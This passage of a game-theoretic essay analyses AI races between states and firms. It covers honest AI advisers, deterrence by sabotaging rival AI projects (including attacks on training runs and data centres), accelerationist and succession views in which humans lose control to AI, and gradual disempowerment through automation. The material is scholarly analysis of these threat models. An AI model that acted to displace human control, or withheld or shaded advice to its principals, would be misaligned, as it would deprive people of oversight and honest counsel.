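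B might also infer the advice without seeing it. Suppose A and B are in identical positions and know that they use the same AI model. The model cannot correctly tell both to race or both to yield, because each would do better to yield if the other raced and to race if the other yielded. It has to randomise or find some difference between them. If one side had more advanced technology, for instance, the model could tell that side to race and the other to yield. That would prevent the collision, but a side that was always told to yield might reasonably look for another adviser.

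How much A benefits from having an adviser known for honesty with outsiders depends on the game. In a stag hunt, A benefits if B can trust the adviser's assurance that A will hold back. In chicken, the same assurance invites B to race, so A would prefer its adviser to keep quiet.

### Does a reputation for madness help?

The argument for looking mad assumes that yielding brings no further demands. In Matrix 3, a side whose rival races gets 3 by yielding and 2 by racing. But if the rival's reputation for madness leads that side to expect new demands that would reduce its payoff by 1.5, yielding is worth only 1.5. Racing is then the better choice, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

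Schelling saw this problem too. He wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only with the implicit assurance that the speaker will not shoot if the other person stops. McManus uses the point to predict when a reputation for madness should help. Her theory separates leaders with extreme preferences from leaders who do not weigh consequences, and madness about some issues from madness about everything:

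| | Mad only about some issues or when provoked | Mad in general |
|---|---|---|
| **Extreme preferences** | Helpful (Hitler in the Sudetenland crisis) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration) |
| **Does not always weigh consequences** | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev in the Berlin crisis) | Harmful (Qaddafi against the Reagan administration) |

Britain's dealings with Hitler illustrate the helpful case. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, called him "half mad" in early September 1938, but after meeting him told the cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences about uniting Germans, and that they gave way partly because they believed, or hoped, that he was extreme only on that issue. She offers the four cases as a test of whether her argument is plausible, because other factors,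 such as each opponent's resolve, also affected the outcomes.

The broader evidence is less favourable to leaders who try to seem mad. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, ran the first statistical test on a large number of cases, using news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness. She found that such a reputation harms general deterrence, meaning a leader's ability to discourage challenges before a crisis begins. In a crisis, it sometimes hurts but may help under certain conditions. She attributes the harm to a commitment problem, in which opponents doubt that a leader who seems mad will leave them in peace. McManus later corrected a coding error in a variable for military capabilities, which changed all the main regression results but left most of the substantive conclusions intact.

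Leaders who seem mad may also behave differently from others, so statistics of this kind cannot easily separate the effects of reputation and conduct. Experiments can vary the reputation alone. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports five survey experiments, which found limited advantages against foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home that could cancel them out. These results are more favourable to the madman theory than most earlier research, though answering a survey is very different from facing a war. In a 2025 talk, also titled *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus argued that perceived madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less so, especially if the reputation is very strong.

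This evidence all concerns leaders who threatened force, and it may not apply to companies that threaten to release a product. For states competing over AI, it suggests that an honest adviser should rarely recommend appearing generally reckless. If a government seemed determined to dominate the world through AI, its rival might see a pause as the first step towards submission. The evidence better supports firmness on one clearly limited issue, combined with a believable promise to stop there.

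### Is deterrence by sabotage a game of chicken?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the most prominent proposal to use threats in AI competition, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in 2025. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence. The methods range from secret interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this response, none should try for a monopoly.

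The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage stops a project before it succeeds. They therefore reject the objection that a victim might not know who had attacked it, because the prospect of losing the project can deter a state even if the saboteur stays anonymous.

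Whether a race is a game of chicken depends on what the threatened state would lose by doing nothing. Suppose A starts to race, and B sees this in time to choose between accepting A's lead and sabotaging the project. With the payoffs of Matrix 3, accepting the lead gives B 3, while sabotage and the conflict that follows leave both sides with 2. This is a game of chicken because B would rather accept the lead, and its threat of sabotage works only if A thinks B is reckless or bound to act.

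Now suppose that A's monopoly would leave B with only 1, because A could then dominate it. B prefers sabotage to that, so it doesn't need to seem mad to deter A. A holds back because it can expect 2 from racing and 6 from restraint. If the two sides chose simultaneously, these payoffs (T 7, R 6, P 2, S 1) would make a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is stable only because B can see the race and stop it before A wins.

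Hendrycks and Khoja have this second situation in mind, since they describe a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to a state's existence. James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against one. His reasons are that the tasks are too complex, nobody can test the systems in real conditions, and the defender can respond with decoys and other means of delivery. If he is right, a state that fell behind could still deter an invasion and would have less reason to risk war through sabotage.

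An honest adviser who told B this would weaken B's threat, because B would learn that it could live with A's lead. If A found out that B knew this, A could race more safely. But as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, stability depends on what leaders believe. A state that wrongly feared a disarming strike might attack, so the same advice could prevent a war.

### Whether the threat would work

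Even if B is willing to carry out the sabotage, it might fail. In the example where successful sabotage leaves A with 2, suppose a failed attempt leaves A with 7. A is then better off holding back only if sabotage succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. If winning is worth 50 to A instead of 7, that threshold rises to about 92 per cent.

*Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the threat of sabotage probably could not deter a state from racing. Developers could restore a damaged model from an earlier version, and an attack on hardware would probably miss much of the hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The threat of delay alone is weak against a state that expects victory to bring lasting dominance. Wider attacks could increase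 the punishment, but they would also make escalation harder to control.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could be useful even against a state that raced anyway, because that state would have to spend resources protecting its project and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable argument that the threat could slow a race, but it does not show that the threat would produce joint restraint.

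The states would also need to agree on what they were forbidding. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They think this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. They add that the limit need not be exact, since threats of retaliation for cyberattacks on the American power grid seem to work without an exact limit.

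That comparison is not very strong, because taking down a power grid is a distinct hostile act, whereas AI developers automate their research gradually. The MIRI essay warns that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. It also finds the proposal circular, because states would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections but might need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

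Uncertainty about where the line is can also make both sides quicker to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, while sabotage deterrence requires states to be ready to strike first. A state that could reach superintelligence before its rival attacked would escape the threat, so the policy might encourage states to rush. In response to similar criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that inspections and a known sequence of escalating responses would reduce them.

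The disagreement affects whether states should protect their data centres. Mazarr wants states to harden, hide and disperse them so that nobody is tempted to attack, and to promise not to attack each other's. Hendrycks and Khoja see heavy protection as a possible sign of hostile intent, because their proposal needs projects to stay vulnerable. Vulnerability can deter a state that would otherwise bid for a monopoly, but if neither state is planning to, protection removes a reason for war. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one country could impose its will, which would make the case for protection much stronger.

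*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, goes further than these critics and claims that sabotage deterrence fails because it does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. Taken literally, this cannot be right if each state has a finite set of options, because every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random. But an equilibrium can include frequent collisions, so the post's concern about miscalculation still holds.

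### Sabotage as the outcome of the game

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose sabotage mainly as a threat that states hope never to carry out. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), rational states do carry it out. The paper starts with a single-round game between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would produce the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

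Root calls this a prisoner's dilemma, and the name fits if sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. It is not chicken, because neither country would stop sabotaging to avoid a clash. Looking reckless would achieve nothing, since the other side would sabotage anyway. An honest adviser would have to recommend sabotage to both countries.

The MIRI essay reports something similar from tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both continued to develop AI, but at a slower pace. The sample is small, but this behaviour looks more like Root's equilibrium than like a standoff in which fear of sabotage keeps everyone from racing.

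Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds differs from that of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the chance to respond can keep both firms at a slower pace. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation on preventing the technology's spread only when the model includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

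## What if some competitors do not want restraint at all?

The countries in Root's model sabotage each other although both would gain from stopping. In a deadlock, however, both rivals prefer a joint race to joint restraint. In Matrix 4 (T 9, P 7, R 6, S 5), each side gets 7 from a joint race and 6 from joint restraint. Even with perfect inspections and complete trust, each side would do best to race and to reject any treaty that stopped the race. A fine of more than 3 for racing would make restraint dominant, but neither side would agree to it because each would get 6 instead of 7.

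If a deadlock harms anyone, it harms people who are not players. Suppose outsiders lose 4 when both sides race and nothing when both restrain. Counting outsiders, the joint race is then worth 10 in total and joint restraint is worth 12. If someone could enforce a treaty, outsiders could get both sides to sign by paying each a little over 1. Without enforcement, they would have to pay each side more than 3 to hold back, or more than 6 in all, which exceeds the 4 they would lose from the race. A legislature can impose the fine on companies within its country whether or not they like it, but no comparable body can impose one on two great powers.

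### Arms races that at least one side preferred

A long race does not show whether the racers would prefer joint restraint. Downs and Rocke (1987) point out in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* that an arms race formally requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation (P) to reducing its arms alone (S). This leaves open whether each side prefers joint restraint (R) to P, and nobody observes joint restraint while the race goes on.

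In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson studied nineteenth- and twentieth-century arms races that did not end in war. They reproduce Samuel Huntington's list of such races, which runs from France and England in 1840 to the United States and the Soviet Union after 1946. They work out each side's preferences separately before combining them into a game, so one side can have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma while its rival has those of a deadlock. They then examine unilateral action, negotiation and tacit bargaining, in which states signal through their actions.

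These methods give a player with the payoffs of Matrix 4 little reason to show restraint. If its rival holds back unilaterally, the player's payoff rises from 7 to 9, and it has no reason to follow. If the rival offers to match the player's restraint, in negotiations or through its actions, accepting would lower the player's payoff from 7 to 6.

Oye counts a situation as deadlock if even one side prefers a joint race to joint restraint, and he thinks "cooperation" has no meaning there. In his trade example, a convinced free trader has nothing to negotiate with a believer in autarky, who prefers mutual protection to mutual openness.

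The disarmament talks of the 1950s are a documented case. The Soviet Union and the United States were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955, and then the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so the game was a deadlock, though it looked like a failure of trust between two sides who wanted a deal. Theorists of cooperation had recommended reciprocity and conciliatory gestures, which address mistrust rather than a side's unwillingness to agree.

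### A belief that the risk is small

Competitors in AI could prefer a joint race for several reasons, and an honest adviser has more to say about some than others. The most ordinary is that they believe racing is not very dangerous.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, put this view forcefully in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is code that people build, own and control. He also made a separate argument, that the greatest risk was that China, rather than the West, would achieve global dominance in AI. Fudenberg and Koh list Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and, in 2026, Cowen among writers who have argued that a rival will press ahead if one side slows down. That is a claim that P is above S, which even someone who strongly favors a joint pause could accept.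 Only the claim that the danger is negligible, together with the benefits of speed, puts P above R.

The RAND model can represent the difference if its shared harm, c, is defined as the danger from racing minus the benefit of getting AI sooner. In Matrix 4, the gain from racing is 2 and c is −1. Suppose c is −1 because the benefit of speed is 1.5 and the player puts the danger at 0.5. If an adviser then establishes that the danger is really 3, c rises to 1.5 and the payoffs become T = 6.5, R = 6, P = 4.5 and S = 2.5.

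This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the adviser must still recommend racing. But because of the news, the player would now sign an agreement on joint restraint, which has become worth 1.5 more than a joint race. The game becomes a stag hunt only when the danger exceeds 3.5. Better evidence may therefore not persuade a sceptic to slow down at first, even if the sceptic accepts all of it.

States have tried before to change a rival's preferences by explaining cause and effect. Oye mentions that American negotiators in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. He also cites Ernst Haas and colleagues, who found that shared ideas about a technology's effects made states see more to gain from cooperation. An AI company's adviser has an advantage over a foreign negotiator because the company has less reason to suspect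 a trick.

### A high value on speed

Other people accept that there is some danger but think delay would do more harm. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. He compared those deaths to murder.

Whether that argument produces a deadlock depends on quantities that an adviser can help to estimate. Suppose a leader wants only to live long enough to receive AI-developed treatments, and expects to receive them whoever wins. Racing brings a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Joint restraint removes that risk but delays the treatments by two years. If the leader has a 1.5 per cent chance of dying in each year, the chance of dying during the delay is about 3 per cent, so joint restraint is better. At 4 per cent a year, that chance is about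 8 per cent, and the leader prefers a joint race. Two leaders who agree on every fact about AI could therefore be playing different games because one is older and more likely to die during the delay.

The adviser could ask how much sooner racing would deliver the treatments. Clinical trials take time no matter how quickly an AI system proposes a drug, and slowing the most general systems need not stop work on narrower medical ones. If the delay were six months instead of two years, even the older leader would lose only about 2 points by waiting. But the adviser could not say how much weight its principal should give to the deaths of people alive today against the loss of future generations. A principal who had considered both and still cared mainly about people alive today would not be making a factual mistake.

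### Acceleration and succession as ideals

A few people would press ahead even if they expected humans to lose control. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began as an online movement in 2022. Its best-known founder wrote as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the head of a computing start-up. The movement's founding notes describe the growth of intelligence as part of a physical tendency for matter to organise itself and use more energy. They also say the movement has no particular allegiance to biology as the basis for life and intelligence. But for many who adopted the label, it mostly meant opposing regulation. Andreessen, who named Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of his manifesto, insisted that machines would remain tools.

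Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has made a more direct case for succession, in which AI takes over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence. In a 2023 talk for a conference in Shanghai, he urged people to "prepare for, but not fear" it. He set out the reasoning again in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

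1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could settle what happens.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton added that people can choose whether to regard such AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

Welcoming succession is what puts P above R. The numbered steps are only a forecast, and the first is a claim about coordination. Someone could accept all four and regret the outcome they predict. That person would see little point in restraint but would not have deadlock preferences, and evidence that states could agree on limits might change their mind.

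In the LessWrong model, losing control has a payoff D, which is negative for most people. For someone who does not mind losing control, D is zero, and racing against a restrained rival has a positive expected payoff at any risk below 100 per cent. For someone who welcomes it, D is positive. Suppose D is half of W, the value of winning, and losing to a rival is worth −W. A joint race is then worth 0.1W at a 20 per cent risk of losing control and 0.2W at a 40 per cent risk, compared with zero if nobody builds. Evidence of greater danger, which would push other players towards restraint, therefore gives this player more reason to race.

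An honest adviser could still ask what kind of successor a race would produce. Sutton speaks of pride in offspring, which suggests that he would not welcome just any machine as a successor. Suppose a worthy successor is worth half of W, but an unworthy one, say a system with no experiences that pursues something trivial, is worth −9W. Then losing control is attractive only if the chance of a worthy successor is above about 95 per cent. Nobody has evidence to justify that confidence, so this kind of successionist has a strong reason to go slowly. The argument would not persuade someone who valued intelligence or growth in any form.

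### When one side wants joint restraint and the other does not

Suppose A has the deadlock payoffs of Matrix 4, and B has the stag hunt payoffs of Matrix 2 (R 6, T 5, P 3, S 1). A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **A races** | 9, 1 | 7, 3 |

A races whatever B does. B would like joint restraint, but if it knows A's preferences, it races too. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives A a payoff of 7 and B a payoff of 3.

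B may not know that A wants to race. Suppose B is 80 per cent confident that A shares its preferences and will hold back. That is above B's threshold of two-thirds, so B holds back. A races and gets 9, while B gets 1. If B's adviser then discovers what A wants and reports it, B races as well, which raises B's payoff from 1 to 3 and lowers A's from 9 to 7.

Learning the truth ended B's restraint, but that restraint was one-sided and rested on a mistake. An adviser who kept quiet for the sake of peace would have lowered its own principal's payoff by 2. If each additional racer adds to the danger, outsiders were better off while B was deceived, but an adviser loyal only to B would have no reason to consider that.

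Compensation could help in some cases. A loses 1 by moving from a joint race to joint restraint, and B gains 3, so B could pay A 2 and leave both better off. Oye notes that states can link dissimilar issues in this way. But the bargain needs enforcement. If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 6 by restraint, so only a payment above 3 would make restraint the better choice for A, and that is more than B gains. The right payment also depends on why A wants to race. A company that thinks the risk is small may accept money, and a government in a hurry for cures may accept a joint medical programme, but it is hard to think of anything a committed successionist would accept.

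### Telling a refusal from a bargaining position

A rival that wants a treaty may claim not to want one in order to get better terms. James Fearon studied this problem in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998). According to the summary in adambrown.info's *Oye explaining cooperation under anarchy*, he objected that games like the prisoner's dilemma explain how states might enforce an agreement but not how they settle its terms. He also argued that expecting a long future together makes agreements easier to enforce but can give each side more reason to hold out for better terms.

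In Matrix 1, for instance, a treaty is worth an extra 1 per round to A. Suppose A could raise that to 1.5 per round by pretending to be uninterested until B made a concession. If 30 rounds remain, A gains by holding out as long as B concedes in fewer than 10 rounds. If only three remain, one round of delay cancels the gain. A refusal early in a long competition is therefore weaker evidence of deadlock than a refusal near the end.

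Governments also pretend to want restraint. In October 1954 a British diplomat, Sir Harold Caccia, suggested to the Americans on behalf of the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that the West could gain a propaganda advantage by proposing a moratorium on nuclear tests, without any risk that Moscow would accept. The American secretary of state approved a recommendation not to make the offer.

Internal documents are better evidence than public offers, but they can take a long time to appear. One of Evangelista's sources was a June 1955 memorandum from the American secretary of defense to the president. The government refused to declassify much of it in 1982 and released the full text only in 1989. Evangelista also stresses that states are not single actors. Pressure for arms can come from inside a government, so the ranking that matters may belong to whichever coalition controls the decision.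 The same could be true of an AI company whose safety staff, investors and chief executive want different things.

A company that rejects restraint may sincerely believe its systems are safe, or it may be bluffing. Rivals who cannot read its files can test this by asking it to accept full liability for accidents. A company that truly thinks its systems are safe should not much mind, because it expects to pay little. If it refuses at any reasonable price, it probably thinks the risk is higher than it admits. This test would not work for extinction, since nobody would be left to collect damages.

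Another test is a temporary gesture. Downs and Rocke quote a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that the United States temporarily halve its nuclear forces, partly by burying missile silos under 20 metres of earth, and make the cut permanent if the Soviet Union followed within six weeks. In Downs and Rocke's own simulations, a state does not know whether its rival will continue its build-up regardless, copy the state's last move, or answer each gesture with a smaller one. A rival that answers with smaller gestures can easily look at first like one that will continue regardless. Downs and Rocke also gave the states a biased view of events, and remarked that a larger bias would make this kind of bargaining almost impossible.

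With the payoffs in Matrix 2, B loses 2 by holding back for one round while A races. If A then follows, B gains 3 in every later round. A 10 per cent chance of that is enough to justify holding back if at least seven rounds remain. A player with the payoffs in Matrix 4 could pretend to follow, since it would lose 1 in each round of joint restraint and gain 2 by breaking it. Pretending is worthwhile for only one round, so several rounds of verified restraint would be good evidence that A was not in deadlock. This assumes that neither side can win the whole contest by racing for one round while the other holds back, which becomes harder to believe as AGI approaches.

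### Do people with power hold these views?

One could object that this gives too much attention to a fringe. Neither Sutton nor Verdon runs a leading AI developer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of AI capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These four lead some of the most advanced AI companies in America. Voicing support for a slowdown is easy, as the test-ban proposal of 1954 illustrates, but one would not expect it from people who thought acceleration good in itself.

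The objection is probably right about succession. The best-known exception is a second-hand account in *Life 3.0* (2017), where the physicist Max Tegmark recalled a party at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, told Musk that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and accused him of being "speciesist". The objection is weaker against more ordinary reasons for deadlock, because people don't need an ideology to believe the danger is small or to be impatient for growth or treatments. Investors who hold such views can also influence the rules without building AI themselves. In 2025 Andreessen's firm helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose restrictive AI laws. Some people oppose intervention for reasons other than speed. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of the 2026 proposals who warned that government action could mainly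 protect established companies and their profits.

Sincere accelerationists can affect the game without being players in it. A manifesto by someone close to A's leadership, or a few prominent employees who share its views, could lower B's confidence in A below B's threshold for restraint, even if A's decision-makers would prefer joint restraint.

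## Which game do firms play when they hand decisions to AI?

Most firms that hand work to AI do not build it, and their managers can delegate without having an opinion about acceleration or succession. A bank may let an AI system approve loans simply because its competitors do. Many such choices add up to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They expect managers and officials at every level to face this competitive pressure, and those who insist on involving people to be replaced eventually by those who do not.

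### Would people with honest advisers stop?

One reply is that people would not knowingly give up control. If AI systems reliably pursued their users' goals, anyone worried about the trend could ask one where it was leading. The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which describes itself as very rough, applies this to the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. They would want truthful AI and have access to it, so they would learn in advance that they were about to lose power. The post calls their situation "very likely an iterated prisoners dilemma", in which cooperation can be stable, and expects coordination to be fairly easy with so few parties. Its author guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

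Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even perfectly loyal AI representatives could solve every collective action problem, and they do not assume that people would be ignorant. In a prisoner's dilemma, an adviser could truthfully tell a manager both that the whole industry was drifting towards a loss of control and that the manager's firm should keep pace with the rest of the industry.

The reply is therefore stronger for a few dozen leaders, who can watch and respond to one another, than for thousands of firms, which cannot. But firms are subject to laws, and an honest adviser to a legislator could recommend a rule that no single firm could impose on the others.

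The same post describes how the reply could fail before any game begins. In its most favourable version of the disempowerment story, people stop wanting the truth. Most buy systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, even though honest ones would still exist, and they treat warnings from people who use the honest systems as attacks on their status.

### Competition that leaves everyone in the same place

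Management researchers use the term Red Queen competition for the pressure on each firm to keep improving just to hold its position. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the idea to organisations in 1996. A firm under pressure looks for improvements, which make it a stronger competitor. Its rivals then look for improvements too, and this puts pressure back on the first firm.

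They found this pattern in the failure rates of Illinois banks. Recent experience of competition helped a bank survive, but older experience could do harm by leaving it with habits suited to conditions that no longer existed.

In *The Red Queen effect*, Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues (2008) extracted more than 4,700 individual actions, such as price changes, new products and added capacity, from almost 77,000 press articles on the major competitors in 11 American industries. For each action, they measured how many days rivals took to respond and how the firm performed. A firm's actions improved its performance, but they also led rivals to act more often and faster, which lowered the firm's performance. The strength of the effect depended on the industry and on the firm's position in the market.

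This is good evidence that firms gain by acting and that rivals take back part of the gain. It does not show a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody observed these industries when no firm was acting. Two of the study's researchers think that such competition makes whole industries fitter. An article from the University of Maryland's Smith School gives their example of US airlines, which became more efficient under pressure from Southwest, although some went out of business first. The two researchers advise more caution in concentrated or slow-growing industries, but still hold that it is always better to act.

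The data also cover only moves that newspapers reported. Firms do not usually announce that they have stopped asking a manager to approve orders, so rivals may respond to this change more slowly than to a price cut.

### A contest for market share

A small model shows when a Red Queen race is a prisoner's dilemma. Two equal firms divide a market worth 100 in proportion to their effectiveness. Racing here means automating, which doubles a firm's effectiveness and costs it k. A firm that automates alone has two-thirds of the combined effectiveness, so the payoffs are:

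- T = 66.7 − k
- R = 50
- P = 50 − k
- S = 33.3

If k is 10, the payoffs are T = 56.7, R = 50, P = 40 and S = 33.3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms automate, and each pays 10 to keep the half of the market it already had.

Racing gains a firm 16.7 − k whatever its rival does, where k is the cost of automating, so restraint is dominant if k is above 16.7. If automation instead saves each firm 5, a firm gets 71.7 if it races alone (T), 55 if both race (P), 50 if both hold back (R) and 33.3 if it holds back alone (S). The game is then a deadlock, in which both firms race and neither would want to end the race, because P is higher than R.

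More capable AI makes the dilemma worse at any given cost. If automation quadrupled effectiveness instead of doubling it, each firm would pay up to 30 to automate, but if both did, each would still have half the market.

No value of k produces a stag hunt or chicken, because a firm gains the same amount from automating whether or not its rival automates. A stag hunt requires T + S to be less than R + P, and chicken requires it to be greater, but in this contest the two sums are always equal.

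That result depends on having two firms of equal size. With ten equal firms, the first to automate gains 8.2 and the last gains 4.7. At a cost of 6, five firms automate and the other five do better to hold back, which resembles chicken. If there are two firms and one starts with 75 per cent of the market, the leader gains 10.7 from automating if the laggard holds back and 15 if the laggard automates too. The laggard gains 15 if the leader holds back and 10.7 if the leader automates. At a cost of 12, the leader therefore wants to automate only if the laggard does, while the laggard wants to automate only if the leader does not, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

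### What would make the contest a stag hunt or chicken

If the two firms are equal, some factor has to make the total depend on whether their choices match. Each row below changes the example in which k is 10.

| Change to the contest | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 50 | 40 | 33.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A firm that automates alone loses 10 in sales, and its rival gains all 10 | 46.7 | 50 | 40 | 43.3 | Harmony |
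| A firm that automates alone loses 10 in sales, and its rival gains 5 | 46.7 | 50 | 40 | 38.3 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.33 |
| Each firm loses 10 if they work differently | 46.7 | 50 | 40 | 23.3 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.83 |
| Errors cost both firms 10 as soon as one automates | 46.7 | 50 | 30 | 23.3 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.67 |
| Errors cost both firms 10 only if both automate | 56.7 | 50 | 30 | 33.3 | Chicken |

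If customers who value human oversight all switch to the firm that keeps it, oversight becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If some cut their spending instead, a firm gains less from being the only one to keep oversight, and, as in a stag hunt, it needs some confidence that its rival will keep it too. An adviser would have to find out which customers would actually switch, since people may say in a survey that they prefer a human and then buy whatever is cheaper.

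Shared standards work differently. If insurers, auditors and suppliers expect a person to sign off each transaction, a firm that automates alone has to maintain two systems. But if its rival automates and the standard changes too, a firm that still waits for signatures is at a disadvantage. That is why the threshold is so high. A standard can keep an industry under human oversight for years, but once the standard changes, automation can be just as hard to reverse.

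The last two rows of the table differ in how errors spread. One firm's faulty system might send bad orders through a supply chain that both firms use, so most of the harm comes when the first firm automates. Or both firms might rely on the same AI model, which fails for both at once. If only one firm used the model, the other could cover for that firm, so the harm comes when the second firm adopts it.

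### When each firm's automation cuts the others' sales

In the contest, the market stays at 100 however many workers lose their jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) drops that assumption. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them reduces spending on its whole industry's products. The firm keeps all the wage savings but bears only its own share of the lost sales, which is 1/N if there are N equal firms.

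Suppose ten firms can each do a task for 100 in wages or 60 with AI, and each displaced worker spends 50 less on the industry's products. A firm that automates one task saves 40 and loses 5 in sales, its tenth of the lost spending, so it gains 35 whatever the others do. If every firm automates one task, each saves 40 but loses 50 in sales. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms' owners lose along with their workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that talks among the firms would not change this.

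Cheaper AI would change the game. If AI did the task for 30 and every firm automated, each firm would save 70 and lose 50, so the owners would prefer this to no firm automating. The workers would still lose their wages, but no firm would want an agreement to limit automation.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task then reduces sales by 35 per cent of the wage but saves the firm 70 per cent. If every task were equally easy to automate, this would be a deadlock over whether to automate at all. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only if AI cost more than 65 per cent of the wage.

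The dilemma returns when some tasks are harder to automate than others. In the paper's illustration with seven firms, total profit would be highest if each firm automated 35 per cent of tasks, but each automates 65 per cent. Each firm's profit therefore rises by less than 2 per cent of its original wage bill, instead of about 6 per cent. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to automate moderately or heavily, although heavy automation is still slightly better for them than none. The advantage of heavy automation over none shrinks to zero as the number of firms grows.

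In the basic model, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem. With seven firms, the tax would be 30 per cent of the wage. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would change how much firms earn but not what they gain from automating one more task. Retraining helps to the extent that displaced workers recover their incomes. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little rather than too much.

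Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that repeated contact would not keep firms restrained, contrary to the hope in the Alignment Forum post that it would do so among a few leaders. They reason that firms cannot observe how much their rivals have automated or easily undo their own investment, and that when there are many firms, nobody can single out a cheat for punishment. The claim about observation seems too strong for large layoffs. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, publicly attributed the cuts to AI. The claim is more convincing for decisions that AI now makes instead of the remaining staff.

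A more serious weakness is the assumption that workers spend half their income on what their own industry sells. This is implausible for accountants or software developers, though closer to the truth for the economy as a whole. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single-industry model understates the harm, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But if other industries lose most of the sales, the firms within one industry gain from automating together, which makes their game a deadlock. Only an economy-wide rule would then address the harm.

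The model uses no data, and the paper acknowledges that displacement is still too small for the effect to be easy to detect.

### Evidence from software

Researchers can watch AI take over work most easily in software, because developers leave a record of every change. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The cumulative effect was 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

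Much less of this reached customers. According to MIT Sloan, the developers started 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

They argue that human work elsewhere in the process limits the gains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weight on both, 2.8 times as much coding raises output by only 24 per cent, and unlimited coding would raise it by 26 per cent.

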